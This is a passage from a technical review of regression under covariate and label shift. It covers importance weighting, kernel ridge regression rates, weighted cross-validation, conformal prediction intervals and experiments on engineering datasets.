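Larger a means smoother functions. For a = 1, which corresponds to functions of one variable with one square-integrable derivative, the exponent is 2/3. Ma and colleagues also proved that no method, weighted or not, can beat this rate in the worst case, apart from the factor log n.

In this bound, the shift has the same effect as dividing the sample size by B. Because the ratio is at most B, any region holding 10 per cent of the test inputs holds at least 10/B per cent of the training inputs. The best λ falls as B rises, so choosing it requires knowing B, but not the ratio at each point.

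The choice between penalising and constraining the norm matters more under covariate shift than without it. Instead of adding λ‖f‖², one can minimise the training error over all functions whose norm is at most that of the true function. Without a shift, both versions attain the best rate. Ma and colleagues constructed shifts, with a = 1 and B growing like n^(2/3), for which the worst-case error of the constrained version never falls below a fixed constant, while the error of the penalised version shrinks like n^(−2/9), up to the log factor. The penalised version does this by using functions with a much larger norm than the true one.

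A bound on the ratio is a strong condition. It fails if the training inputs follow N(0, 0.9) and the test inputs N(0, 1), and also for the ratio exp(2x − 2). For such cases, Ma and colleagues require only that the mean of w² be at most some number V². For exp(2x − 2), that mean is e⁴. They weight the examples and cap the weights at √(nV²). For kernels with bounded eigenfunctions, this gives the same rate with V² log³n in place of B log n. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) summarises the literature as showing that unweighted kernel ridge regression is optimal under either condition, but Ma and colleagues' theorem for the weaker condition is about the weighted fit.

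All of this assumes that H contains the regression function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, dropped that assumption and allowed any weights v(x). Each choice of v makes the training data stand for some input distribution, and the fit approaches f_v, the best approximation in H under that distribution. Their bound has the form

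distance from f_test ≤ (a term that shrinks with n) + ‖f_v − f_test‖

where f_test is the best approximation under the test inputs. The last term never shrinks. For the line fitted to a parabola without weights, its square is the 32 calculated above. With the correct weights it is zero, and if H contains the regression function it is zero for any weights, so one may choose them to reduce the variance.

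Their rate for correctly weighted fits depends on three numbers: r, from ½ to 1, for the smoothness of f_test; s, from 0 to 1, for the richness of H; and u, from 0 to 1, for how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. The squared error shrinks like

n^(−2r / (2r + s(1 − u) + u))

When the weights are bounded, u = 0 and the rate is the same as without a shift. For r = s = ½, the rate slows from n^(−2/3) at u = 0 to n^(−1/2) at u = 1. Capping the weights at a level that rises with n brings the rate arbitrarily close to n^(−2/3). But these rates do not cover two normal distributions of equal width with different means, because the moments of weights such as exp(2x − 2) grow too fast to meet the tail condition, even for u = 1.

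The result on misspecification is also limited, because Gogolashvili and colleagues assume that a best approximation exists in H. The Gaussian kernel can approximate any square-integrable function arbitrarily closely, so for that kernel a best approximation exists only if the regression function is itself in H. The theorem therefore shows that weights are needed for linear, polynomial and additive kernels and for approximations with a fixed number of features, but it does not cover a Gaussian kernel fitted to a curve with a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues also suggest that large neural networks may resist covariate shift because greater capacity brings a model closer to the correctly specified case.

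Later work has extended these results without changing the basic division. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, cover many other losses, including the one for predicting quantiles. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) studies a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* examines time and memory use, and repeats that weights are necessary in the misspecified case. In 2026, Liu and Guo described the theory for shifted inputs as rich, with sharp guarantees for kernel methods, while the same questions for continuous targets remained much less explored.

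These rates don't apply without overlap, because B and V² are then infinite. Two functions that agree wherever there are training inputs fit the data equally well, however much they differ elsewhere. A correct parametric model can still extrapolate. For example, points between 0 and 1 determine a line everywhere. A Gaussian kernel can't, because its similarities fade with distance, and its prediction therefore returns to zero far from the data, whatever the targets were.

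### Cross-validation

Researchers usually choose between models by cross-validation, in which they hold out part of the training data, fit on the rest, and measure the error on the held-out part. Under covariate shift, this estimates the error for inputs distributed like the training inputs rather than the test inputs. In the parabola example, cross-validation would give an error of about 3 for the flat line and about 35 for the line 4x − 3. On the test inputs, the two errors are swapped.

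Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each held-out loss by its density ratio. They proved that when one example is held out at a time, the average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the test error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss and any learning method, as long as the ratio is known and finite.

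One test of weighted cross-validation fitted lines to 150 noisy points from a wave-shaped curve. The training inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ½, and the test inputs followed one with mean 2 and standard deviation ¼. Cross-validation chose the power γ to which the training weights were raised. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing γ by the test error itself gave 0.069. Estimating both input densities from data, with 100 test inputs, made the errors only slightly larger.

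This shift was hard in one respect, because the weights reduce the 150 examples to an effective sample of about 10. But the test distribution is narrower than the training distribution, so no weight exceeds about 29. Weights with heavier tails are riskier. Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog (2016) in which weighted estimates were consistently below the true error. An unbiased estimate can be too low in most samples if the rare examples with huge weights are usually missing, though that may not be the whole explanation.

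### Prediction intervals

Conformal prediction turns the output of any regression model into intervals that contain the true value with a guaranteed probability, such as 90 per cent. The usual version sets aside some calibration examples, records how far the model misses each, and makes the intervals wide enough to contain about 90 per cent of those misses. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the test example could swap places without changing their joint distribution.

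Covariate shift can change the coverage of a prediction interval. Suppose the estate agent's model is within £20,000 of the price for 95 per cent of houses but only 60 per cent of flats. An interval of ±£20,000 then covers 93 per cent of prices when flats make up 5 per cent of sales, and 81 per cent when they make up 40 per cent. If the model's errors had the same distribution for houses and flats, coverage would not change.

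Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired the guarantee with density ratios. Their method, for a miss rate of α and n calibration examples, works as follows:

1. Fit a model f on separate training data.
2. For each calibration example, record the miss Vᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)| and the weight w(Xᵢ).
3. For a test input x, add w(x) to the sum of the calibration weights, and divide every weight by this total. The resulting shares add up to 1.
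4. Assign each calibration example's share to its miss Vᵢ, and assign the test input's own share to a miss of infinity.
5. Find the smallest distance h such that misses of at most h have a combined share of at least 1 − α. The interval is f(x) ± h.

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction. The weights are right because P(Y|X) is the same for all n + 1 examples. If we pool the examples without recording which is the test example, the probability that any given one is the test example is therefore proportional to its density ratio. The test example's miss is then a random draw from the pooled misses, with these probabilities as the weights. Since the test example's Y is unknown, its miss is also unknown, and the method sets it to infinity as a precaution.

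That assumption makes some intervals infinitely long. If the test input's own share exceeds α, the shares of the finite misses add up to less than 1 − α, and no finite h is enough. Suppose the agent wants 90 per cent coverage and has 20 calibration sales, 19 houses with a weight of 0.63 each and one flat with a weight of 8. The calibration weights add up to about 20, so a new flat has a share of 8/28, or 29 per cent. This is above the α of 10 per cent, so every flat gets an infinite interval. With 1,000 sales in the same proportions, the share is under 1 per cent and the interval is finite.

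More data doesn't help without overlap. As the training density at x approaches zero, w(x) grows without limit and the test input's share of the total weight approaches 1, so the interval becomes infinite. The theorem assumes overlap, but an infinite interval is reasonable without it, because the calibration data contain no information about Y at such an x.

The guarantee is an average over test inputs and possible calibration sets, so coverage can be lower for some inputs or in a particular run. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting makes coverage more variable because it reduces the effective sample size, n_eff. Tibshirani and colleagues observed this on measurements of aerofoil noise. Weighting restored the average coverage, but the spread between runs closely matched that of ordinary conformal prediction with n_eff calibration examples and no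 shift. Lawal and colleagues traced infinite intervals to small effective calibration samples rather than to errors in estimating the weights, since exact weights produced them as often as estimated ones.

The density ratio is usually unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell test inputs from calibration inputs, and use the odds it assigns to "test" as the weight. The constant that converts these odds to a density ratio cancels in step 3. One of their classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps the weight at 99, so with enough calibration examples the method can return a finite interval even where there are no training data.

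## Theory of shifted targets

A model that has learned the regression function needs no correction under covariate shift, but it usually does under label shift, because the regression function changes.

### How the relation changes

Let w(y) = q(y) / p(y). Bayes' rule gives q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x), and the unchanged conditional p(x|y) equals p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). Substituting the second into the first gives p(y|x) w(y) divided by q(x) / p(x). That divisor is the training average of w(Y) at x, so

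q(y|x) = p(y|x) w(y) / E_train[w(Y) | X = x]

At each input, target values that have become more common gain probability, and the divisor rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. Multiplying by y and integrating gives the new regression function:

E_test[Y|x] = E_train[Y|x] + Cov_train(Y, w(Y) | x) / E_train[w(Y) | x]

The covariance is taken over training examples that share the same x. If w increases with y, the higher targets among them get more weight, so the regression function rises at every x where Y varies. In the noise-free case, Y does not vary at any given x, so the covariance is zero and the regression function does not change. Every label shift is then also a covariate shift.

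In the running example, training targets at x follow N(x, 1) and w(y) = exp(y − 1). Weighting the training density by w(y) raises its mean by 1, so test targets at x follow N(x + 1, 1). *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (Choi, 2026) shows that if Y given x is normal with variance σ²(x) and w(y) is proportional to exp(βy), the mean rises by βσ²(x) and the variance stays the same. The correction to the mean is therefore larger where the targets are noisier.

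More data and a more flexible model don't help. With unlimited training data, a fully flexible model learns f(x) = x exactly, but its test error is 2, while the lowest possible error is 1. In the covariate-shift example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, adding an x² term removed the excess error. Adding terms can't remove it here, because the model is already correct for the training distribution.

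### A change in spread

Label shift can change the slope as well as the level. Keep X given Y = y at N(y/2, ½), and let the test targets have mean 0 and variance v. Then X has variance v/4 + ½, its covariance with Y is v/2, and the best slope is

(v/2) / (v/4 + ½) = 2v / (v + 2)

| Variance of test targets | Best slope | Lowest possible error | Error of y = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
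| 2 (as in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the targets cluster near zero, an extreme input is probably mostly noise, so the best prediction is closer to zero than 2x, the value given by inverting x = y/2. With widely spread targets, an extreme input probably comes from an extreme target, and the slope of the best prediction approaches 2 as v grows.

At v = 0.5 the old model's error falls from 1 to 0.625, so someone who monitors only the error would see an improvement. But the best model for those targets would have an error of 0.4.

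Narrowing and widening the targets also affect importance weighting very differently. At v = 0.5, no weight exceeds 2. At v = 6, the weights are proportional to exp(y²/6) and the mean of w² is infinite. This happens whenever the variance of the targets at least doubles, and the effective sample size, as a share of the training sample, then tends to zero as the sample grows.

### Known weights and wrong weights

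Suppose first that someone knows w(y) exactly. Gogolashvili (2026), in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, studied kernel ridge regression with each squared error multiplied by w(yᵢ). If the weights never exceed W, the squared distance from the best approximation to the test regression function shrinks like

(W/n)^(2r / (2r + s))

with r for smoothness and s for the richness of the function space, as before. The exponent is the same as without a shift, and no method can improve on the rate in the worst case. A covariate shift with a bounded density ratio has the same rate.

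Gogolashvili argues that, with unbounded weights, label shift is more robust than covariate shift because heavy tails slow the rate only under covariate shift. The comparison is uneven because the label shift theorem applies only when the test mean of w(Y) given x is below a single constant at every x. That mean is at least q(x) / p(x), so the ratio of input densities must also be bounded, and a bounded ratio preserves the rate under covariate shift too.

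The two shifts differ more clearly when the weights are wrong. If someone weights by ŵ(y) instead of w(y), the unrestricted fit approaches

E_train[Y ŵ(Y) | x] / E_train[ŵ(Y) | x]

In the running example, weights proportional to exp(βy) lead to the prediction x + β, whose error exceeds the minimum by (β − 1)². The excess is 0.25 at β = ½ and 1 at β = 2, the same as with no weights. Above β = 2, the error is larger than with no weights. The weights determine which function a sufficiently flexible model approaches under label shift, whereas under covariate shift it approaches the same function whatever the weights.

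Gogolashvili's statement that this bias vanishes only if ŵ = w is slightly too strong. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, and without noise in Y given X, any positive weights lead to the right function.

In a simulation of label shift, Gogolashvili drew 200 training targets from N(0, 0.25) and 200 test targets from N(1.5, 0.09), added noise of variance 0.09 to each target, and set X to the cube root of the result. The best predictor is about 0.74x³ in training and 0.75 + 0.5x³ in the test set. At x³ = 1.5, the training predictor gives 1.10 and the test predictor gives 1.5. Unweighted fits had clearly higher errors than weighted ones, both with a quadratic kernel, which can't represent the curve, and with a cubic one, which can. In a matching covariate-shift simulation, by contrast, the cubic kernel needed no weights. The label shift was extreme, since half of the test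 targets lie more than three training standard deviations above the training mean, where a sample of 200 usually has no examples.

### Finding the weights without test targets

Test inputs carry indirect information about w, because the ratio of input densities at x is the training average of w(Y) there:

q(x) / p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy

The left side can be estimated from inputs alone and p(y|x) from training data, so only w is unknown. In the example, the left side is exp(x − ½) and the solution is w(y) = exp(y − 1). With K classes, the problem would be a set of linear equations in K unknowns, but with a continuous target it is an integral equation.

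The equation for the weights may have more than one solution. According to *ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the solution is unique if and only if zero is the only function of Y whose training average, given x, is zero for every x. This condition fails, for example, when Y is the fuel level in a tank and x is the reading of a gauge that shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full. The two readings give only two equations, which can't determine a weight for every fuel level.

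### Why the equation is hard to solve

Even a unique solution may be out of reach in practice, because averaging over p(y|x) smooths away detail in w. In the example, the average of sin(4Y) over N(x, 1) is

e⁻⁸ sin(4x) ≈ 0.0003 sin(4x)

Multiplying the true weights by 1 + ½ sin(4y) changes them by up to 50 per cent but changes the ratio of input densities by less than 0.02 per cent. The equation is ill-posed because very different weights can give nearly the same ratio. Distinguishing these two sets of weights using only inputs would take hundreds of millions of test examples.

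In the *Supplementary Materials* to ReTaSA, Kim and colleagues quantify the damping for normal distributions. They split w into components, from smooth to increasingly wavy, and suppose that the input equals the target plus noise. Averaging multiplies component i by

λᵢ = [signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)]^(i/2)

and solving the equation divides by the same factor. In the running example, twice the input equals the target plus noise, and both have variance 2, so λᵢ = 2^(−i/2). An error in the shape of the tenth component therefore grows 32-fold. If the noise variance were nine times the signal variance, it would grow 100,000-fold, and if it were one-ninth, by a factor of only 1.7. So the weights are hardest to estimate when the inputs say little about the target, which is also when label shift tends to change the regression function most.

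The usual remedy is regularisation, which accepts some bias in exchange for stability. Tikhonov regularisation, the method behind ridge regression, multiplies each component by λ / (λ² + α) instead of 1/λ. With α = 0.01, it multiplies errors in the tenth component by about 3 instead of 32, but it recovers only 9 per cent of that component of the true weights.

Predictions of the mean can suffer much less than the weights. In the running example, differentiating the integral equation with respect to x leads to

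E_test[Y|x] = x + d/dx log[q(x) / p(x)]

so the new regression function depends on w only through the ratio of input densities. That ratio is exp(x − ½), whose logarithm has slope 1, which gives x + 1 again. With enough data, even the weights with the ripple would lead to predictions within 0.001 of the right ones. The formula relies on normal noise of constant variance, and erratic weights still make a fit to a finite sample noisier.

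### Four estimators

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses **kernel mean matching** to find weights for the training targets without estimating densities. A kernel turns each input into a function, and the average of these functions summarises the input distribution. Zhang and colleagues choose the weights that bring the reweighted average for the training inputs as close as possible to the average for the test inputs. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The main difficulty is choosing the kernel's width. Changing the width also changes the measure of closeness, so cross-validation can't compare the results.

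**L² matching.** Nguyen, du Plessis and Sugiyama (2015), in *Continuous Target Shift Adaptation in Supervised Learning*, proposed a method they could tune by cross-validation. They write w as a sum of Gaussians centred on the training targets. Each w implies a density for the test inputs, and they choose the w that minimises the integrated squared difference between this density and the actual one. They model the difference between the two densities directly instead of estimating each density separately.

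On simulated data with 300 training and 300 test examples, the average test error was 0.28 with L² matching, 0.31 with kernel mean matching and 0.50 without weights. The lowest possible error was 0.225. The repeated cross-validation was slow, with L² matching taking about 8,900 seconds and kernel mean matching taking 61.

Nguyen and colleagues created a label shift on ten benchmark datasets by keeping only test examples whose targets fell within a chosen band. L² matching did better than both kernel mean matching and no weights on eight of them. Kernel mean matching did worse than no weights on three, and on one of these, elevators, its error was more than twelve times the unweighted error. Bad weights can therefore increase error far more than the shift they are meant to correct.

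In **ReTaSA**, Kim and colleagues solve the integral equation directly. They estimate the densities by kernel smoothing, apply Tikhonov regularisation, and obtain the weights at the training targets by solving one system of linear equations. They proved that the estimate converges to the true w as both samples grow, the first such guarantee for continuous targets. The proof assumes that the inputs and targets lie in bounded ranges where their densities stay above a positive constant. Density estimation also needs rapidly more data as the number of inputs rises, so for problems with many inputs they first replace the inputs with a trained model's prediction of Y. Label shift still holds after this step, as it does when the inputs are replaced by any fixed function of them.

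They tried the method on two real datasets. One task was to predict the heights of baseball players from their weights, with outfielders as the test set. The other was to predict temperature from humidity in the Hungarian city of Szeged, training on January to October and testing on November and December of each year. The table gives the average reduction in squared error, in per cent, compared with no weights:

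| Source of the weights | Baseball | Szeged |
|---|---|---|
| The actual test targets | 12.7 | 35.6 |
| ReTaSA | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| Kernel mean matching | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| L² matching | −5.9 | −8.4 |

The Szeged results varied between years, with standard deviations of 16 to 65 percentage points. L² matching performed best in the paper that introduced it but did worse than no weighting on both datasets here, so the ranking of these methods is far from settled. Kim and colleagues justified the label-shift assumption by the direction of causation, from height to weight and from temperature to humidity, but they split the data by playing position and by month. P(X|Y) stays fixed under such splits only if, for example, outfielders weigh the same on average as other players of their height.

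**Spectral estimation.** Liu and Guo treat the same matching problem as kernel mean matching, but estimate w as a whole function and allow several kinds of regularisation, including early-stopped gradient descent. They derived the first explicit rate that depends only on sample size and smoothness. Let m be the number of labelled training examples, and also the number of test inputs, that go into estimating w. Measured in the kernel's norm, the error shrinks like

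m^(−ι / (2ι + 2))

where ι is larger when w lies mostly in components that the inputs reveal well. This is the best possible worst-case rate under their conditions. At ι = 1 it is m^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Ridge-type regularisation gains nothing from ι above 1, though other kinds do.

They then use the estimated weights in a regression on n further labelled examples. There are two regimes:

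- **m^(ι/(ι+1)) ≥ n.** The regression has the same rate as ordinary kernel regression without a shift.
- **m^(ι/(ι+1)) < n.** Errors in the weights dominate, and the rate is slower.

At ι = 1, the faster regime requires m to be at least n². Leaving constants aside, a regression on n = 1,000 examples would need m = 1,000,000 labelled examples for the weights alone. Few people would have this split in practice, since they would use more of the million examples for the regression. If one pool has to supply both samples, the exponent of the guaranteed rate is its no-shift value multiplied by ι/(ι+1), so at ι = 1 the exponent is halved.

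Liu and Guo call the requirement "somewhat stringent" and leave more efficient procedures to future work. The requirement may be stricter than necessary for prediction, because their proof controls the error of w in a norm that gives heavy weight to wavy components, which hardly affect the predicted mean in the running example.

### Prediction intervals

In 2024, Kim and colleagues knew of no work on prediction intervals for regression under label shift. Several papers have since appeared, most in 2026.

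Label shift reduces coverage when it moves the regression function away from the centre of the intervals. In the running example, the interval x ± 1.645 covers 90 per cent of training targets but only 74 per cent of test targets. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports a significant drop in coverage after the test molecules were subsampled unevenly. Weighted conformal prediction restored coverage using weights from three estimators originally designed for classification.

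The weighted method for covariate shift needs one change. It uses the test example's own weight, which is now w(y) for an unknown y. Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, therefore test every candidate value separately:

1. Estimate w by matching input distributions, with w written as a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces.
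2. Estimate the density of Y given x in training, and multiply it by w to obtain the density for the test distribution.
3. For a candidate y, give each calibration example the weight w(Yᵢ) and the test example the weight w(y), then divide by the total.
4. Add the test example's share to the shares of all calibration examples whose targets are no more plausible than y under the adjusted density.
5. Keep y if the sum exceeds the permitted miss rate α.

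The method was developed to predict the severity of illness among publicly insured hospital patients, for whom few outcomes were available. It can also use a few labelled test examples.

Because of step 3, the exact prediction set can be unbounded. Choi proves that this happens whenever w(y) is proportional to exp(βy) and β is not zero. In the running example, the 1,000 calibration weights add up to about 1,000, so a candidate with a weight above 111 has more than 10 per cent of the total, and the 90 per cent prediction set must include it. Every y above 5.7 has such a weight, so the set contains all of these values whatever x is. A million calibration examples would raise this threshold only to 12.6. Under covariate shift, by contrast, infinite intervals arise only at inputs with very large weights. The problem doesn't arise if Y has a known upper limit, or if w falls towards zero in both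 tails, as it does when normally distributed targets become less spread out.

Choi's practical methods leave out the test example's weight, which keeps the sets finite but loses the general coverage guarantee. They also adjust the prediction. In the running example, weighting alone restores 90 per cent coverage by widening the interval to x ± 2.28, which is still centred 1 too low. Moving the centre to x + 1 brings the half-width back to 1.645. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (2026) tests an adjustment of this kind. The adjustment produced shorter intervals than methods without it, at comparable coverage, but every method lost some coverage as the shift grew.

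The paper links that loss to the use of pseudo-labels. These are a model's own predictions for the test inputs, and they replace the missing targets when estimating w. In the running example, the old model predicts x and the test inputs have a mean of 1, so the pseudo-labels also have a mean of 1, while the true targets have a mean of 2. Fitting weights of the form exp(βy) to these pseudo-labels gives β = ½ instead of 1.

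Choi describes a remedy that adjusts the predictions using the estimated β, estimates β again and repeats. Here the successive estimates are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, approaching 1. But if the original predictions are too high by δ, the process converges to a target mean that is too high by 2δ.

When no single estimate is trustworthy, Choi proposes a sensitivity analysis that combines the prediction sets for a range of plausible shifts specified by the user. In the running example, if the user allows any β from 0 to 2, the centre can lie anywhere from x to x + 2, and the combined interval is at least 5.3 wide instead of 3.3. In experiments on three regression datasets, repeated estimation came close to the coverage obtained with the true weights when the data identified the shift well. When the data did not identify it well, the sensitivity analysis could prevent failures, but coverage could still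 fall short if the chosen range left out the true shift.

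## Experiments that split the data on inputs

Lawal and colleagues tested prediction intervals under covariate shift, with and without overlap, on seven engineering datasets. They split each dataset in three ways: at random, gradually along a physical variable, and at a cut-off.

### Seven datasets, two kinds of split

Lawal and colleagues call the split at a cut-off the hard split. It divides the datasets as follows:

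| Dataset | Target | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| CCPP | Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of a hull | Froude number up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Decay of a ship's turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 and 27 knots |
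| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of a jet engine | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide level | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

The Froude number is a boat's speed relative to the length of its hull. Energy, Naval and C-MAPSS come from simulators, Yacht from towing-tank tests, and the others from physical measurements.

The gradual version, the soft split, assigns each example at random, with a probability that depends on the same variable:

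P(training) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5z))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the variable exceeds its mean. The training set receives 82 per cent of the examples one standard deviation below the mean, 18 per cent of those one above, and 5 per cent of those two above, and the test set receives the rest. An example's odds of landing in the test set are exp(1.5z), so the density ratio is exp(1.5z) times a constant and does not have to be estimated. An example one standard deviation above the mean gets 20 times the weight of an example one below.

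In the first five datasets, the variable that decides the split is also an input to the model, so the soft split is an exact covariate shift with overlap. The hard split removes the overlap.

C-MAPSS and Air Quality are instead split on variables that the model doesn't receive as inputs, like the dose of contrast agent in the tumour example. The C-MAPSS model receives sensor readings and the number of cycles an engine has run, but not the type of fault. The same readings can correspond to a different remaining life if the fan is failing. In Air Quality, the model estimates carbon monoxide from low-cost sensors whose response changes in winter and as they age, but the date is not an input. Each input falls outside its training range in at most 1.6 per cent of the test hours. In both datasets, the training and test inputs largely overlap while P(Y|X) changes, and Lawal and colleagues class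 both hard splits as conditional shifts. The soft versions aren't pure covariate shifts either, because they also select on fault type and time.

### Coverage with and without overlap

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods for producing intervals that should contain 95 per cent of the targets. The methods included Gaussian processes (a Bayesian relative of kernel regression whose intervals widen with distance from the data), several kinds of neural network, models built from decision trees, and four conformal methods. All tuning used only training data.

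With a random split, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of test targets on every dataset, as their guarantee implies. But when Lawal and colleagues used records from the same C-MAPSS engine for both model fitting and calibration, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. The model had been fitted to records from the calibration engines, so its errors on them were smaller than its errors on new engines.

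Under the soft split, the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 96 to 89 per cent, but its coverage in the worst subgroup of each dataset averaged 79 per cent. The weighted method, which corrects for the shift, covered 95 per cent of the targets for which it gave a finite interval.

The hard split did far more damage. Average coverage was between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval, and no method was reliably better than the rest, though seven datasets give little power to detect such a difference. The following table shows how much the typical method's prediction error grew from the random to the hard split, and how often the weighted method gave an infinite interval, which amounts to declining to answer:

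| Dataset | Growth in error | Infinite intervals, soft split | Infinite intervals, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.6-fold | 26% | 97% |
| Energy | 5.6-fold | 54% | 100% |
| CCPP | 1.4-fold | 0% | 95% |
| Yacht | 70-fold | 76% | 100% |
| Naval | 14-fold | 0% | 100% |
| C-MAPSS | 1.4-fold | 1% | 37% |
| Air Quality | 2-fold | 0% | 68% |

Coverage averaged 46 per cent on the five datasets without overlap and 81 per cent on the two conditional shifts. These two examples don't show that conditional shift is milder in general, because the relation between inputs and outputs can change by any amount.

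The Gaussian processes had some of the highest coverage under the hard split, but their intervals were very wide. On Naval, one version covered every test target with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. A Gaussian process's behaviour away from the data depended on its kernel, and the training data provided no basis for choosing one. Choosing the kernel by validation on training data cut the coverage of the conformal Gaussian process from 100 to 54 per cent on Naval and raised it from 25 to 72 per cent on Energy. Across all the methods that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement on validation data correlated with improvement under the random and soft splits (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but barely with improvement under the hard split (0.04).

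### When the weighted method declines to answer

Under the hard split, the weighted method gave infinite intervals for 85 per cent of the test inputs, averaged over the seven datasets. On the five datasets without overlap the figure was 98 per cent, and infinite intervals are the right response there. The method gave finite intervals for about eight Concrete examples per run, but these covered only 67 per cent of the targets. On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, its finite intervals covered 97 and 95 per cent of the targets, but this coverage is not guaranteed, because weights based on X cannot correct a change in P(Y|X).

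Under the soft split, the infinite intervals come from small calibration samples, as they did for the estate agent with 20 sales. Only about 22 of Yacht's 308 examples are left for calibration, and their weights add up to roughly 22, so any test input with a weight above about 1.2 gets an infinite interval. Most test inputs have weights above that because the split puts most of the high speeds in the test set.

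Errors in the estimated weights did not cause the infinite intervals. On the six datasets with a known ratio, the method gave infinite intervals for 28 per cent of test inputs with exact weights and 26 per cent with estimated ones. Coverage of the remaining targets was 94 and 95 per cent respectively, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the difference in infinite intervals came from Concrete, where the exact weights were more uneven and gave an effective sample size of 28, compared with 38 for the estimated weights. The method needed more calibration examples like those that dominate the test set.

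The main advantage of a soft split over real-world data is that experimenters know the true ratio, so they can compare exact weights with estimated ones.

### What happened to the targets

A split on inputs usually changes P(Y) as well. Concrete gains strength with age, a hull meets more resistance at higher speeds, and a power plant produces less on a hot day, so splitting on age, speed or temperature may put some test targets outside the training range. Some of the error attributed to new inputs could then come from predicting new target values.

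This matters most for models built from decision trees. A tree divides the inputs at a series of cut-offs and predicts a constant within each region, so its prediction stops changing beyond the last cut-off. A random forest averages training targets, so it can never predict a value above the largest one. On Yacht, resistance climbs steeply above a Froude number of 0.35, and no tree-based method covered any of the test targets. Lawal and colleagues do not report the range of the targets on each side of the split, but many of the test values are probably higher than any training target.

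Energy shows a similar failure with a different cause. Averaged over buildings, a random forest and a conformal tree method predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40 per cent glazing, exactly what they had learned for 25 per cent. The observed average was 25.4. Tree-based methods covered between 2 and 4 per cent of the targets. An ensemble of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while a Gaussian process moved back towards its overall average and predicted 21.9. Heating loads in this dataset run from about 6 to 43 kWh/m², mostly because the buildings have different shapes, so 25.4 is an ordinary value that the trees could have predicted. They failed because they had no training data from which to learn a cut-off between 25 and 40 per cent glazing.

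On Naval, the distribution of the target, compressor decay, probably did not change between training and test. The dataset's 11,934 rows match a full grid of 9 speeds, 51 levels of compressor decay and 26 levels of turbine decay, and the two highest speeds account for exactly the 2,652 test rows. If the data is such a grid, compressor decay has the same distribution at every speed. Prediction error still grew 14-fold, so new inputs can make predictions much worse even when P(Y) stays the same.

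The split alone cannot show how much of Yacht's 70-fold increase comes from new inputs and how much from new targets. Scoring the test examples whose targets fall within the training range separately from the rest would help separate the two. The hard split is still useful for measuring practical things, such as how a model trained on slow boats performs on fast ones. It is less informative about deployment in general, where the relation between X and Y can also change, for example if a heatwave coincides with a worn turbine.

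### Gaps and clusters

Testing on the middle of an input's range instead keeps most targets within the training range. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) sorted each dataset by one input, trained on the two outer thirds and tested on the middle third, and repeated this for every input. If the target rises or falls steadily with that input, the test targets lie between the two groups of training targets.

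These "gap" splits still change P(Y). In the running example, where Y is X plus noise, the mean of Y is zero on both sides of a gap split, but its variance is 2.47 in the training set and 1.06 in the test set. Few test targets lie outside the range covered in training, so an error in the gap is much easier to attribute to missing inputs than an error beyond a cut-off. Foong and colleagues found that mean-field variational inference, a common approximation for Bayesian neural networks, can be badly overconfident in such gaps. The linearised Laplace method, an older approximation, did much better for small networks.

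Both designs shift one input at a time. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) shifted many at once in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups examples with similar inputs, to split each of three public datasets (house prices, concrete and wine) into two clusters. The more spread-out cluster supplied 90 per cent of the training data and 10 per cent of the test data, and the compact cluster supplied the rest of both.

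Both clusters appear in both the training and test sets, so this is a covariate shift with overlap. The density ratio is 9 in the compact cluster and 1/9 in the other, so 1,000 training examples have an effective sample size of about 123. Slavutsky and Blei used the splits to test a Bayesian method whose prior depends on the test inputs, and its error was lower than or comparable to that of three alternatives on every dataset. All the methods used a linear model, which is probably misspecified for these data, so the result may not carry over to more flexible models.

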